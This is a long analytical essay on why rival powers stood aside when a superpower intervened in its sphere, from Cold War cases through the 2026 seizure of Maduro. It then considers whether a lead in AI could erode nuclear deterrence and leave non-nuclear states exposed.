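In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles and some 42,000 troops to Cuba. He wanted to protect the island and to reduce the American lead in missiles that could reach the other side's territory, and historians still argue over which aim mattered more. American aircraft photographed the launch sites in October. Kennedy blockaded the island and prepared to invade. Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

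In return, Kennedy offered an assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba. His brother Robert also told Dobrynin privately that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months. Kennedy had made the assurance conditional on UN inspection of the withdrawal, but Castro, furious that Khrushchev had settled the matter without him, refused to allow it. Kennedy therefore never made the pledge formal, and in November he added the condition that Cuba must not export revolution. The Nixon administration nevertheless confirmed the understanding in 1970, and the United States did not invade.

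Washington kept up the pressure on Cuba in other ways, including an economic embargo, sabotage and attempts to kill Castro. Responsible Statecraft's *Trump's sphere of influence gambit is sloppy, self-sabotage* describes this as the usual American policy towards a neighbour that had managed to join a hostile camp. Even so, Moscow had obtained a conditional American promise not to invade Cuba, whereas Washington never obtained a similar Soviet promise for Hungary.

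Moscow could do this because it reached Cuba before the Americans did, at the invitation of a government that controlled its territory and was ready to fight. Once Soviet soldiers were on the island, an American invasion would have meant killing them. American garrisons protected West Germany in the same way, but Nagy's Hungary had no such protection. A rival power's best chance of contesting a sphere usually comes before it would have to force its way in.

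Even with this head start, Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles, because the United States controlled the surrounding sea and he was not willing to fight for it. He had brought the two superpowers closer to nuclear war than they had been over Hungary or would be over Czechoslovakia. His success in Cuba also made Washington quicker to use force elsewhere. Galati sees the Dominican intervention as a precedent for acting against any Latin American country that threatened to become a "second Cuba".

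When American troops invaded the small island of Grenada in October 1983, they fought several hundred armed Cubans, mostly construction workers. The UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9, and the Soviet Union again only protested.

### The seizure of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American aircraft struck targets in and around Caracas while special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on a military base. They flew him and his wife to New York to face drug-trafficking charges, and American officials described the raid as law enforcement.

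President Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela. De Waal (2026) points out in *Europe Faces the Gone-Rogue Doctrine* that the administration instead made a deal with Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, and left the rest of the government in place. Trump found a willing replacement for Maduro within days and did not need an occupying army, whereas Moscow had failed to find one for Dubček in 1968.

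The administration had announced its wider aims a few weeks earlier in its National Security Strategy, where a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine claimed American primacy in the Western Hemisphere and a right to keep out "hostile foreign incursion or ownership of key assets". After the raid, the State Department declared, "This is OUR Hemisphere", and Trump said that nobody would question American dominance there again (DePetris 2026, *No, America is not adopting a 'spheres-of-influence' doctrine*). Cold War presidents had avoided such language.

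Russia and China condemned the raid and called for Maduro's release, but neither used force. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Venezuela in 2025 that contained no promise to defend it, and most of Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine. A Chinese envoy had met Maduro in Caracas hours before his capture. The foreigners who died defending him were Cubans, 32 by Cuba's count. Four days after the raid, American forces seized a Russian-flagged oil tanker in the North Atlantic after pursuing it from the Caribbean, and Russia protested again.

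### Divided spheres or American primacy

Many commentators concluded that the great powers were dividing up the world again. De Waal cites Fiona Hill, an adviser to Trump in his first term, who says Trump yearned to sit down with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping and divide it up. Laïdi (2026), in *The Spheres-of-Influence Illusion*, sums up the logic he sees in all three capitals as "Ukraine is yours, Greenland is mine, Taiwan is theirs".

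Patricia Kim argues in Brookings' *Redrawing global boundaries?*, a written exchange among seven experts, that Beijing would probably welcome a tacit division of this kind. Latin America matters much less to China than its own neighbourhood does, so China would lose little by deferring to Washington there and could expect Washington to accept Chinese primacy in East Asia in return.

Thomas Wright, in the same exchange, thinks this misreads American policy, because Washington is claiming a region for itself without allowing China one, an approach he calls "spheres for me but not thee". Ryan Hass likewise sees no sign that Washington means to cede Asia to China or parts of Europe to Russia. Their case is strong on Asia. Taiwan was due to receive $11 billion in American arms, and Laïdi himself notes that the alliances with Japan, South Korea and Australia were intact. Hass's claim about Europe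 is more doubtful, since in November 2025 the administration had proposed a peace plan under which Ukraine would give up land it still held.

China had not accepted the American claim either. William Galston, another of the Brookings experts, reports that Chinese investment in South America totalled about $223 billion over two decades, and that Beijing published a policy paper in December 2025 showing it did not intend to pull back. Laïdi reports that the United States' share of Latin America's foreign trade has fallen from nearly 60 per cent in 2003 to about a quarter now. With China so well established in trade and investment, the Americas are an American sphere only in military terms. Responsible Statecraft argues that no Latin American government would invite Chinese or Russian bases and that neither country would accept the invitation. Galston is less sure, and thinks China may have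 a potential military foothold.

Early 2026 therefore looks more like American primacy than a division of the world. Russia and China let the raid happen, which is a tacit concession in the narrow sense, but they could not have stopped it, just as Moscow could not have saved Árbenz. Their inaction doesn't show that Trump had promised them anything in return. Melanie Sisson, also writing for Brookings, suggests a simpler explanation, that Beijing kept calm because Trump seemed willing to let Venezuelan oil keep flowing to China.

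Even without a bargain, other governments can use the American precedent. Galston warns that if Washington cites a Chinese threat to justify taking Greenland from Denmark, Beijing can justify taking Taiwan in a similar way. Franck and Weisband made the same argument, and it has the same limit here. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than Trump's to Greenland, and Beijing will not base a decision about war on whether it has a legal phrase to cite. The precedent would do more to weaken an American protest and other countries' support for it.

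By March 2026 Laïdi was writing about possible American intervention in Cuba. Kennedy had assured the Soviet Union that the United States would not invade, at a time when the Soviets could put missiles and 42,000 troops on the island. Russia withdrew the last Soviet combat troops in 1993.

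## Why the rival power stood aside: five explanations compared

An explanation of why rival powers stood aside also has to fit the cases in which they risked war. The United States did not fight for Hungary or Czechoslovakia, but it risked war over West Berlin, which had only small Western garrisons. The Soviet Union sent troops and missiles to Cuba, though it had not fought for Guatemala and later did not fight for the Dominican Republic.

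There are five common explanations for why a rival power stands aside. It may fear nuclear war, or lack the forces to win locally. It may care less about the country than the intervening power does. It may be following a tacit rule that each side leaves the other's sphere alone. Or another crisis, such as Suez or Vietnam, may take up its attention and troops. Several of these can be true at once, so it helps to see which conditions changed when the outcome changed.

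### Ten cases side by side

The American warhead totals below are official. Those up to 1961 come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the later ones from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet totals are outside estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table republished by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. That table's American figures are 25 per cent above the official total for 1956 and about 1 per cent below it for 1968, which gives some idea of how far to trust its Soviet ones. The figures for the Polish case cover only strategic warheads, those meant for long-range attack, and are Pentagon estimates for January 1981 reprinted in Norris and Cochran's *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997).

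In Guatemala, Cuba and the Dominican Republic the Soviet Union was the rival power. In the other cases it was the United States and its allies.

| Case | Warheads, US / Soviet | Stronger on the spot | Troops already there | Rival's prior commitment | Competing crises | Rival's warnings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Berlin 1948–49 | 50 / 0 (1948) | Soviet Union | Western garrisons | Occupation rights, pledge to stay | Chinese civil war | US bombers sent to Britain | West held on by airlift |
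| East Germany 1953 | 1,169 / 120 | Soviet Union | Soviet army | None | Korean War | None | Soviet army crushed rising; West did not fight |
| Guatemala 1954 | 1,703 / 150 | United States | None | None | Soviet succession struggle | None | Árbenz fell; Moscow did not fight |
| Hungary 1956 | 3,692 / 426 | Soviet Union | Two Soviet divisions | None | Suez | None; an assurance instead | Soviet army crushed revolution; West did not fight |
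| Berlin 1961 | 22,229 / 2,471 | Soviet Union | Soviet in the east, Western in the west | To West Berlin only | None comparable | Yes, over West Berlin | Wall stayed; so did the West |
| Cuba 1962 | 25,540 / 3,322 | United States | 42,000 Soviet troops | Public promises of help | Berlin | That an attack could mean war | Missiles left; no invasion |
| Dominican Republic 1965 | 31,139 / 6,129 | United States | None | None | Vietnam | None | US troops took control; Moscow did not fight |
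| Czechoslovakia 1968 | 29,561 / 9,399 | Soviet Union | No permanent Soviet force | None | Vietnam | One weak protest | Invasion ended reforms; West did not fight |
| Romania 1968 | 29,561 / 9,399 | Soviet Union | None | None | Vietnam | Johnson's public warning | No invasion, and probably no plan for one |
| Poland 1980–81 | 9,000 / 7,000 (strategic) | Soviet Union, against a large Polish army | Soviet garrisons | None | Afghanistan | Repeated, mainly of sanctions | No invasion; Polish martial law |

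Prior commitment matches the outcomes best. The rival power accepted a serious risk of war in the three cases where it had committed itself beforehand (West Berlin in 1948 and 1961, and Cuba), and did not use force in the five interventions where it had made no commitment. This does not prove that commitments cause resistance, because governments make promises where they already care about the outcome, and in all three cases the rival also had troops in place. Adding Korea would weaken the match, since the United States fought there in 1950 without having promised to.

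### Fear of nuclear war

By these figures the United States had nearly nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1956 and about three times as many in 1968. The change was larger than those ratios suggest, because few Soviet weapons could reach American cities in 1956. Norris and Cochran put the Soviet long-range bomber force that year at 40 aircraft, which could carry 120 weapons in total. The Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert, so an American first strike might have destroyed many of them on the ground. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, estimates that American bombers could deliver 3,000 warheads. That is probably somewhat high, since his total for the whole stockpile exceeds the official one.

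Norris and Cochran count 1,713 Soviet strategic warheads by 1968, about two thirds of them on missiles, against which the United States had no working defence. They call their Soviet figures tentative because Moscow published almost nothing and American agencies disagreed, but no plausible correction would change the comparison. The United States could have hoped in 1956, but not in 1968, to come through a general war badly damaged but still functioning. Even in 1956, many more Soviet weapons could reach its European allies.

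Washington stood aside both times despite its nuclear superiority. Its earlier nuclear monopoly had not kept the two countries out of the Soviet sphere either. Communists took full control of Hungary and Czechoslovakia in 1947 and 1948, when the United States had 13 and then 50 warheads and the Soviet Union had none. Kanet notes that in 1944–45 American representatives in Romania could not even meet local politicians, in case this led to conflict with the Soviets. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain restraint that began before either side had the bomb. However, a few dozen bombs were a small advantage over the Red Army, and Americans had just fought one world war and did not want another.

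*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, so the United States could neither keep its superiority nor use it. Hungary is a hard test of that claim because the American lead was still large. Robert Amory of the CIA wanted to use that lead, but apparently no one acted on his proposal.

Governments also made nuclear threats they had little intention of carrying out. On 5 November 1956, the day after Soviet troops attacked Budapest, Bulganin sent Britain and France notes that hinted at rocket attacks if they did not stop fighting in Egypt. Békés calls this the most outspoken military threat of the Cold War, yet Soviet leaders had decided not to confront the West over Egypt. Threats are therefore a poor guide to which crises were the most dangerous.

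Fear of nuclear war was a reason for caution in every case after 1949, including Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. By itself, it does not explain why governments ran the risk over Berlin and Cuba but not over Hungary.

### How much risk is worth running

A simple calculation shows how fear of war and the value of a country work together. Suppose a rival power has to choose between resisting and standing aside. Standing aside is worth C to it. Resistance either succeeds, which is worth B, or leads to general war, which is worth W, a very large negative number. If p is the probability that resistance leads to general war, resisting is worth (1 − p)B + pW on average. The rival should resist only if

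(1 − p)B + pW > C.

Collecting the terms in p gives B − C > p(B − W), and therefore

p < (B − C) / (B − W).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest probability of general war at which the rival power still does better by resisting than by standing aside.

If B is 10, C is 0 and W is −1,000 for a country like Hungary, the critical risk is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. Standing aside is much more harmful when the victim is a treaty ally or West Berlin, because other allies would then doubt that the United States would defend them. If C is −50 and the other values stay the same, the critical risk is 60/1,010, or about 6 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure what Hungarian independence was worth to the United States.

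The limit for West Berlin is six times the limit for Hungary whatever the value of W, because both fractions have B − W as the denominator. A war ten times as destructive would cut both limits to roughly a tenth. The nuclear balance therefore affects how much risk a government should run overall, but not where it should run more. That depends on how much it would lose by standing aside in each place.

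The formula also suggests why the American lead in 1956 made so little difference. If general war would have been only a tenth as bad for the United States, with W at −100, the critical risk over Hungary rises to 10/110, or about 9 per cent. That should have made Washington bolder, but American officials thought open intervention might well start a general war. If they put the chance at, say, one in three, a limit of 9 per cent would rule out sending troops, as would a limit of 1 per cent.

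Recognising Nagy's government or offering Moscow a bargain carried much less risk, so the formula does not explain why Washington tried so little else.

The formula simplifies the real choices. An expedition to Hungary could have failed without starting a general war. Suppose that, if general war does not follow, resistance succeeds one time in five and otherwise leaves the rival no better off than if it had stood aside. The critical risk for Hungary then falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, even before counting the soldiers who would have died. The formula also treats p as a number that leaders know, although Eisenhower and Dulles disagreed about how rational Soviet leaders were. And it gives p a single value, although the danger would have depended on what each side did after the first move. Standing aside is also dangerous, because an opponent who gets away with one invasion may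 try another.

### Local military inferiority and the Berlin airlift

Each time a rival power let an intervention go ahead, the intervening power had stronger forces in the area. This almost fully explains why the Soviet Union stood aside in the Americas. The West had large armies in Europe, but they could not easily have reached Hungary, and General Wheeler thought American forces were too weak to intervene in Czechoslovakia.

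Military inferiority alone does not explain why the West stood aside, because the West kept West Berlin despite being weaker there. Soviet forces surrounded the city's Western garrisons and could have overrun them quickly. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the city, which Kanet describes as a test of the West's commitment to its positions in central Europe. The United States and Britain flew in food and coal for the next eleven months. To stop the airlift, Stalin would have had to shoot first, at unarmed transport planes, and he chose not to. The West could therefore hold the city without defeating the Soviet army.

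In Hungary and Czechoslovakia, Western troops would have had to cross a border and open fire on Soviet soldiers. Moscow was in the same position over the Dominican Republic, but in Cuba the United States would have had to attack. A rival power's decision to stand aside therefore seems to depend more on whether it would have to start the fighting than on whether it could win.

Wheeler was right about what the United States could do in August 1968, but its local inferiority was also partly a result of the previous twenty years of policy. NATO governments had built forces to defend Western Europe, and none of them had paid for an army that could drive the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

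### Unequal stakes

Kanet describes American interests in Eastern Europe as "largely derivative and secondary". Washington cared more about avoiding nuclear war, containing Soviet power and keeping the Western alliance together, and judged events in Eastern Europe largely by their effect on those aims. Soviet leaders saw the region as a buffer against attack and a base for operations against the West. They also wanted a bloc of states modelled on their own, because such a bloc helped justify communist rule at home. In Kanet's view, the region's military value declined as warfare changed, and its economies eventually became a drain on Moscow. The political motive lasted longer, which helps explain why reform alarmed Soviet leaders even in a country that meant to stay in the Warsaw Pact.

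Moscow had its own critical risk. Suppose that keeping Hungary was worth 10 to Soviet leaders, losing it −200 and general war −1,000. They should then have been willing to accept a risk of war of up to 210/1,010, or about 21 per cent. An American government whose limit was 1 per cent could not have matched that, and if each side had a rough idea of the other's limit, the Americans had little reason to start a confrontation.

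Berlin in 1961 is the closest comparison, because the nuclear balance and the surrounding Soviet army were the same for both halves of the city. In July President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to keeping its troops in West Berlin, its access to the city and the freedom of the people there, but he made no such promise to East Berliners. On 13 August the East German government began to seal the border. The Western powers considered this a breach of the agreements on the city, but their soldiers did not pull down the barriers. Kennedy sent about 1,500 soldiers along the motorway from West Germany to show that the route was still open. In October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie for most of a day in a dispute over American officials' right to enter East Berlin. The United States was defending its own rights in the city and did not use force to let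 East Germans out.

This is the best evidence that stakes mattered more than the military balance. It also shows that a government can raise its own stakes. Americans had no obvious reason to care more about two million West Berliners than about nearly ten million Hungarians, except that their government had promised to defend West Berlin and other allies were watching.

It is hard to judge in advance what a rival will fight for, as Stalin discovered over Korea. According to Kramer, Stalin concluded from the Berlin blockade that military probes in Europe were too dangerous, and looked to Asia instead. Before approving a North Korean attack, he tried to find out what the United States was committed to defending. Acheson's speech of January 1950 and reports from Soviet spies suggested that this did not include South Korea. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, pointed out that the Americans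 had "lost a giant, China" without intervening and would hardly fight over something smaller. Stalin still warned him to expect no Soviet rescue if the Americans intervened. They did intervene, largely because Truman feared that ignoring an open invasion would encourage others.

Some evidence that American stakes in Hungary were low predates the inaction that those low stakes are meant to explain. American planners were already recommending means short of force in 1953, and no state in the region had an American treaty or garrison. Before October 1956, a Soviet official could have predicted that the Americans would risk more for West Berlin than for Budapest.

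### Suez and Vietnam

Distraction could explain why the West stood aside. Western soldiers were still fighting in Korea when the East Germans rose in June 1953, and the Soviet interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia coincided with the Suez crisis and the Vietnam War. The table includes no Soviet invasion at a quiet time, so it cannot show whether a less preoccupied West would have acted differently.

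On 28 October 1956, the day before Israel attacked Egypt, Richard Davis wrote his paper against military intervention and Defence Secretary Wilson publicly ruled out military involvement. Suez probably cost the Hungarians some diplomatic support, but the United States was not going to send troops anyway.

The United States also did not use force when communists seized power in Prague in February 1948 or when Jaruzelski imposed martial law in 1981, although it was not fighting a major war at either time. And a government can take risks during another crisis, as Kennedy did when he confronted Khrushchev over Cuba while the dispute over Berlin was still open.

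An exposed position elsewhere makes it more dangerous for a power to resist its rival, even if it has plenty of troops to spare, because the rival can retaliate there. In 1962 Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would seize West Berlin if the United States attacked Cuba, and in August 1968 Rusk warned that Moscow could respond to American pressure over Czechoslovakia by putting pressure on West Berlin.

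### Did the superpowers follow a tacit rule?

Keal and Békés both think that the superpowers' restraint was more than a series of separate calculations. Testing this requires something that governments following a rule would do but merely prudent ones would not. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Keal cites in *International Order and Spheres of Influence* (1983), argued that people who share a habit merely behave alike, while people who share a rule also criticise anyone who breaks it and generally accept that such criticism is justified.

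Each superpower wanted the other to respect its sphere and criticised it for crossing lines, but neither admitted the same duty in return. Lodge told the Soviet delegate in 1954 to stay out of the hemisphere. When Kennedy announced that missiles had been found in Cuba, he complained that Moscow had put them in an area with a special historical relationship to the United States and had changed the status quo. Khrushchev did not accept that he had broken a rule. He replied that the United States had missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border, and that Cuba was entitled to defend itself. American officials did not accept Soviet complaints about Western propaganda and subversion in Eastern Europe either.

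American officials' private statements are also mixed. Davis in 1956 and Carter in 1980 both acknowledged legitimate Soviet security interests in Eastern Europe, but that is not the same as granting Moscow a right to invade. The Joint Chiefs would not rule out Hungary as a future ally. Rusk denied in 1968 that there was any understanding about spheres, although the Soviet record of his July talk with Dobrynin comes close to implying one.

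Békés says the public saw the upheavals inside the Soviet bloc as real conflicts between East and West, but that policymakers did not. Yet Eisenhower plainly saw a danger to the West in Hungary, because he worried that a desperate Kremlin might start a global war. Békés could fairly answer that Eisenhower feared Soviet panic and had no intention of challenging Moscow for control of the country. Even so, Eisenhower may have held back because he feared war rather than to honour an agreement.

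Békés's term for relations after 1953, "compelled coexistence", fits the evidence better than his phrase "tacit agreement". He writes that both blocs gradually realised they had to tolerate each other to avoid a third world war. In that account, the danger of war explains most of the rival power's restraint, and an agreement adds little to the explanation.

An expectation of restraint grew over time. Kanet dates the settled arrangement to the late 1950s and thinks it rested partly on "parallel actions or even non-actions" by the two sides. This date fits the cases better than Békés's starting point of 1945. When Khrushchev argued for invading Hungary, Malin's notes do not record him citing any understanding with Washington. By August 1968 Soviet leaders had seen the West hold back over East Germany, Hungary and the Berlin Wall, and they told Johnson that the invasion of Czechoslovakia did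 not affect American state interests. Keal's thesis is therefore more convincing for 1968 than for 1956, and Western restraint in Hungary helped create the expectation that Moscow relied on twelve years later.

Even in 1968, the Soviets could only predict that the United States would stand aside, and their apparent missile alert suggests that Moscow was not certain of this. Kim Il Sung had made the same sort of prediction, incorrectly, from American inaction in China.

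### Had the West conceded Eastern Europe?

If a government stayed out of its rival's sphere because it had accepted a rule, and not merely because it lacked the means to act, it would stay out even when interfering became easier or safer.

The United States and its allies did interfere when they saw such opportunities. Their aid to Tito helped Yugoslavia stay out of the Soviet sphere. From 1949 the CIA and British intelligence sent armed émigrés into Albania to overthrow its communist government. Yugoslavia's defection had isolated Albania from the rest of the bloc, which made it look like an easy target. The operation failed, and most of the agents died or were captured. Governments that thought Moscow was entitled to control the region would probably not have adopted either policy. But neither policy involved attacking Soviet troops, which the West never tried.

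Western governments also passed up some fairly safe opportunities. In 1956 Washington hesitated to deal with Nagy and never seriously considered a mutual withdrawal, although neither step would have required sending American troops into Hungary. A tacit rule could account for this, but so could poor planning, dislike of Nagy and the rush of events. The surviving records favour these more ordinary reasons, because officials objected to measures as dangerous, premature or bad for the alliance, and no official is on record as rejecting a measure because it would violate Soviet rights.

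NATO admitted Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic in 1999, less than eight years after the last Soviet soldiers left Hungary and Czechoslovakia. This suggests the West had never accepted the old line as permanent. But it is weaker evidence than the aid to Tito, because the Soviet Union no longer existed and any understanding with it could have lapsed.

The evidence for a rule would be stronger if a document showed American officials rejecting a safe and useful measure on the ground that Hungary or Czechoslovakia belonged to Moscow. It would also be stronger if a document showed Soviet leaders treating American restraint as an obligation and offering restraint elsewhere in exchange. The closest evidence so far is Brezhnev's boast about Yalta to the captive Czechoslovak leaders, and he had good reason to exaggerate. Dobrynin's full reports from the summer of 1968 and the closed Russian military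 files might show how confident Soviet leaders were and why.

In 1956 the United States could have devastated the Soviet Union, and in 1968 it had troops close to the Czechoslovak border, so "unable to act" is not quite right. But it could not rescue either country at a risk its leaders would accept, and they had largely decided this before the crises began. The West conceded Hungary and Czechoslovakia in the sense that it had given up fighting for them, but it did not accept that Moscow had a right to them. Its restraint therefore depended on how dangerous and damaging resistance looked at the time.

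## Which states nuclear weapons would protect from an AI leader

Hungary and Czechoslovakia had no nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet army. A state that has them is much harder to coerce, and some writers on AI expect this to remain true even if one country pulls far ahead in AI. Others think a large enough lead would let that country disarm its nuclear rivals. Nearly all of them write about the United States, China and Russia, and few discuss what either outcome would mean for a country like Hungary.

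### Why nuclear weapons limit coercion

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment make the case for continued deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. They argue that a state with a second-strike capability can threaten devastation in reply to any attack, so a stronger opponent cannot safely push it too far on its territory or its government's survival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow. The United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times richer than North Korea and cannot make it give up what it cares about most.

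The critical-risk formula shows why this protection does not automatically cover other states. Suppose a nuclear-armed state values keeping its independence at 0, losing it at −900 and general war at −1,000. Its critical risk is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent, so an invader should believe that it would fight. If the invader instead attacks a non-nuclear neighbour whose loss the nuclear-armed state values at −10, the critical risk falls to 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, although the weapons are the same. An alliance can raise that figure, but the neighbour cannot create a guarantee by itself.

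Second-strike capability also protects the intervening power, because anyone who defends the target state risks nuclear war. If AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, non-nuclear states without a guarantor will be about as exposed as Czechoslovakia was.

The interviewer asked whether a country with superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every field) could use economic, informational or cyber means to coerce both nuclear and non-nuclear states. Winter-Levy answered only for nuclear-armed states, though he mentioned that the United States lost in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite overwhelming technological superiority. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so a lead in technology does not guarantee political control over a non-nuclear country. But both had to fight for many years, and North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese arms.

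### Could an AI leader disarm a nuclear power?

An attacker could undermine a second strike by destroying the other side's weapons, by cutting the communications that leaders need to order their use, or by shooting down the missiles that survive. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept these methods out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the race, but it wins if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's cost doesn't change.

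Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. At two American rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and most of that went on engineering and analysis. The device a satellite uses to determine its orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Savings on this scale could pay for radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and huge numbers of interceptors in orbit.

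In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale finds that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible option. Most of the defender's weapons are then in silos, ports and garrisons whose positions the attacker knows, and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. He estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare such an attack once its AI lead was large enough.

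Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any attacker could be sure enough of success. It would have to find every submarine at the same moment across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. Mobile launchers are also hard to track, and the defender can make them harder to track without advanced AI by hiding them under netting, building decoys or driving them faster.

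The attacker also could not rehearse the strike against the real target. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads because an untested system seemed to have found every target. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either, since British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order it if the government has been destroyed.

Missile defence would need the largest improvement. Pimpale reports that the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit, and suggests adding about 100,000 in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which takes the prospect of an AI-enabled attack seriously, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, because most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.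 By that ratio, Pimpale's 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place, and fewer of the faster Russian or Chinese ones. Better interceptors would improve the ratio, but Pimpale's plan depends on the first strike leaving very few missiles to intercept.

Much also depends on whether defenders can adapt in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and that the first of a new class of missile submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. An AI leader could in principle move faster. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects AI to help those hiding as well as those searching, for example by steering decoy submarines or faking satellite images, so any advantage may be short-lived and hard to measure.

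Frightened governments could also respond quickly in more dangerous ways. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that they might install systems that retaliate automatically or let more people order a launch. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that AI could make a preventive strike more feasible. But they count this as a reason not to race, because nuclear powers that feared losing their weapons would move closer to hair-trigger alert.

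The sceptics have the stronger case on Russia and China, mainly because an attacker who is 95 per cent sure of success still has a one-in-twenty chance of losing cities. They are less convincing about small arsenals and about very fast AI progress, which Lalwani concedes could change the answer. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that China could probably preserve its deterrent because it has its own AI industry, that Russia might keep its weapons but decline until it collapsed politically, and that the smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

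If an AI leader could disarm every rival, no outside power could protect a non-nuclear state from it. Pimpale writes that such a country "could credibly threaten to win just about any war", which includes wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

A partial ability to disarm rivals would probably hurt non-nuclear states first. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute over whether it matters that a first strike could destroy, say, 90 per cent of an arsenal. Many academics think it does not, because the remaining tenth would still be devastating, but American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A rival might still use the remaining tenth to deter an attack on its own existence. Its threat to fight for another state was already harder to believe, however, and an AI leader that expected to lose fewer cities would be readier to defy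 that threat.

Alliances could make it harder to disarm a nuclear state. Pimpale notes that a country planning to disarm the United States might have to deal with British and French weapons at the same time, because of NATO's mutual defence commitment, though he finds it "extremely unclear" that Britain and France would honour it. But an ally's nuclear guarantee doesn't protect a state if that ally is the AI leader. Hungary and Czechoslovakia were both invaded by their own nuclear-armed ally, the Soviet Union.

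### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Early in 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one country lasting dominance, rather than wait to find out whether their nuclear weapons still worked. Fear of sabotage would then discourage countries from seeking such dominance. The three called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended the idea against its critics that September.

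Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas this kind of sabotage would come before the AI leader had attacked anyone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what it might involve, from cyberattacks on data centres and the cutting of their cables to missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high above the United States to wreck its electronics. He takes the United States as the AI leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the argument into three claims:

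1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage.
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney thinks the first claim is about 70 per cent likely and the other two about 60 per cent each. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole argument (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that a person can find every step more likely than not and still expect the argument to fail.

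Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act, or that they would be able to. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably observe one another's progress. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, but the Modern War Institute expects no equivalent evidence when someone first deploys a superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, says the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons.

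Delaney answers some of these objections. A threat can deter even if nobody has announced exactly what would trigger it, and a rival could begin with cyberattacks and escalate slowly enough for its opponent to understand. Computing power is also concentrated in large, visible sites. But escalating slowly also gives the AI leader time to bury its data centres or spread its training over many places.

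If sabotage worked, it would protect non-nuclear states as a side effect, since no country would become dominant enough to threaten everybody. But China would be acting to save itself, and Delaney's first claim requires China to expect near-total defeat. An AI lead could be large enough to coerce a small country long before it looked that dangerous to a great power. Until it did, the saboteur would have little reason to act, and the great powers' fear of each other would not protect the small country.

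A successful stand-off might also end in a bargain. Delaney thinks the United States and China could agree to slow down and advance together. Non-nuclear states would then face two AI leaders, and their safety would depend on whether those two competed for their support or each stayed out of the other's neighbourhood.

### What an AI leader could do to a non-nuclear state

An AI leader could use much more ordinary means against a country without nuclear weapons, since it would not have to find submarines or build a missile shield. Other states already use several of these means without any great lead in AI.

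Cyber operations are the most obvious. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists devastating cyberattacks among the things a country might do with a large AI lead, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as proof that AI can now find security flaws. He doubts anyone could simply hack a nuclear power's warning systems, which are among the best protected anywhere. A small country's hospitals, banks and power companies are much easier targets.

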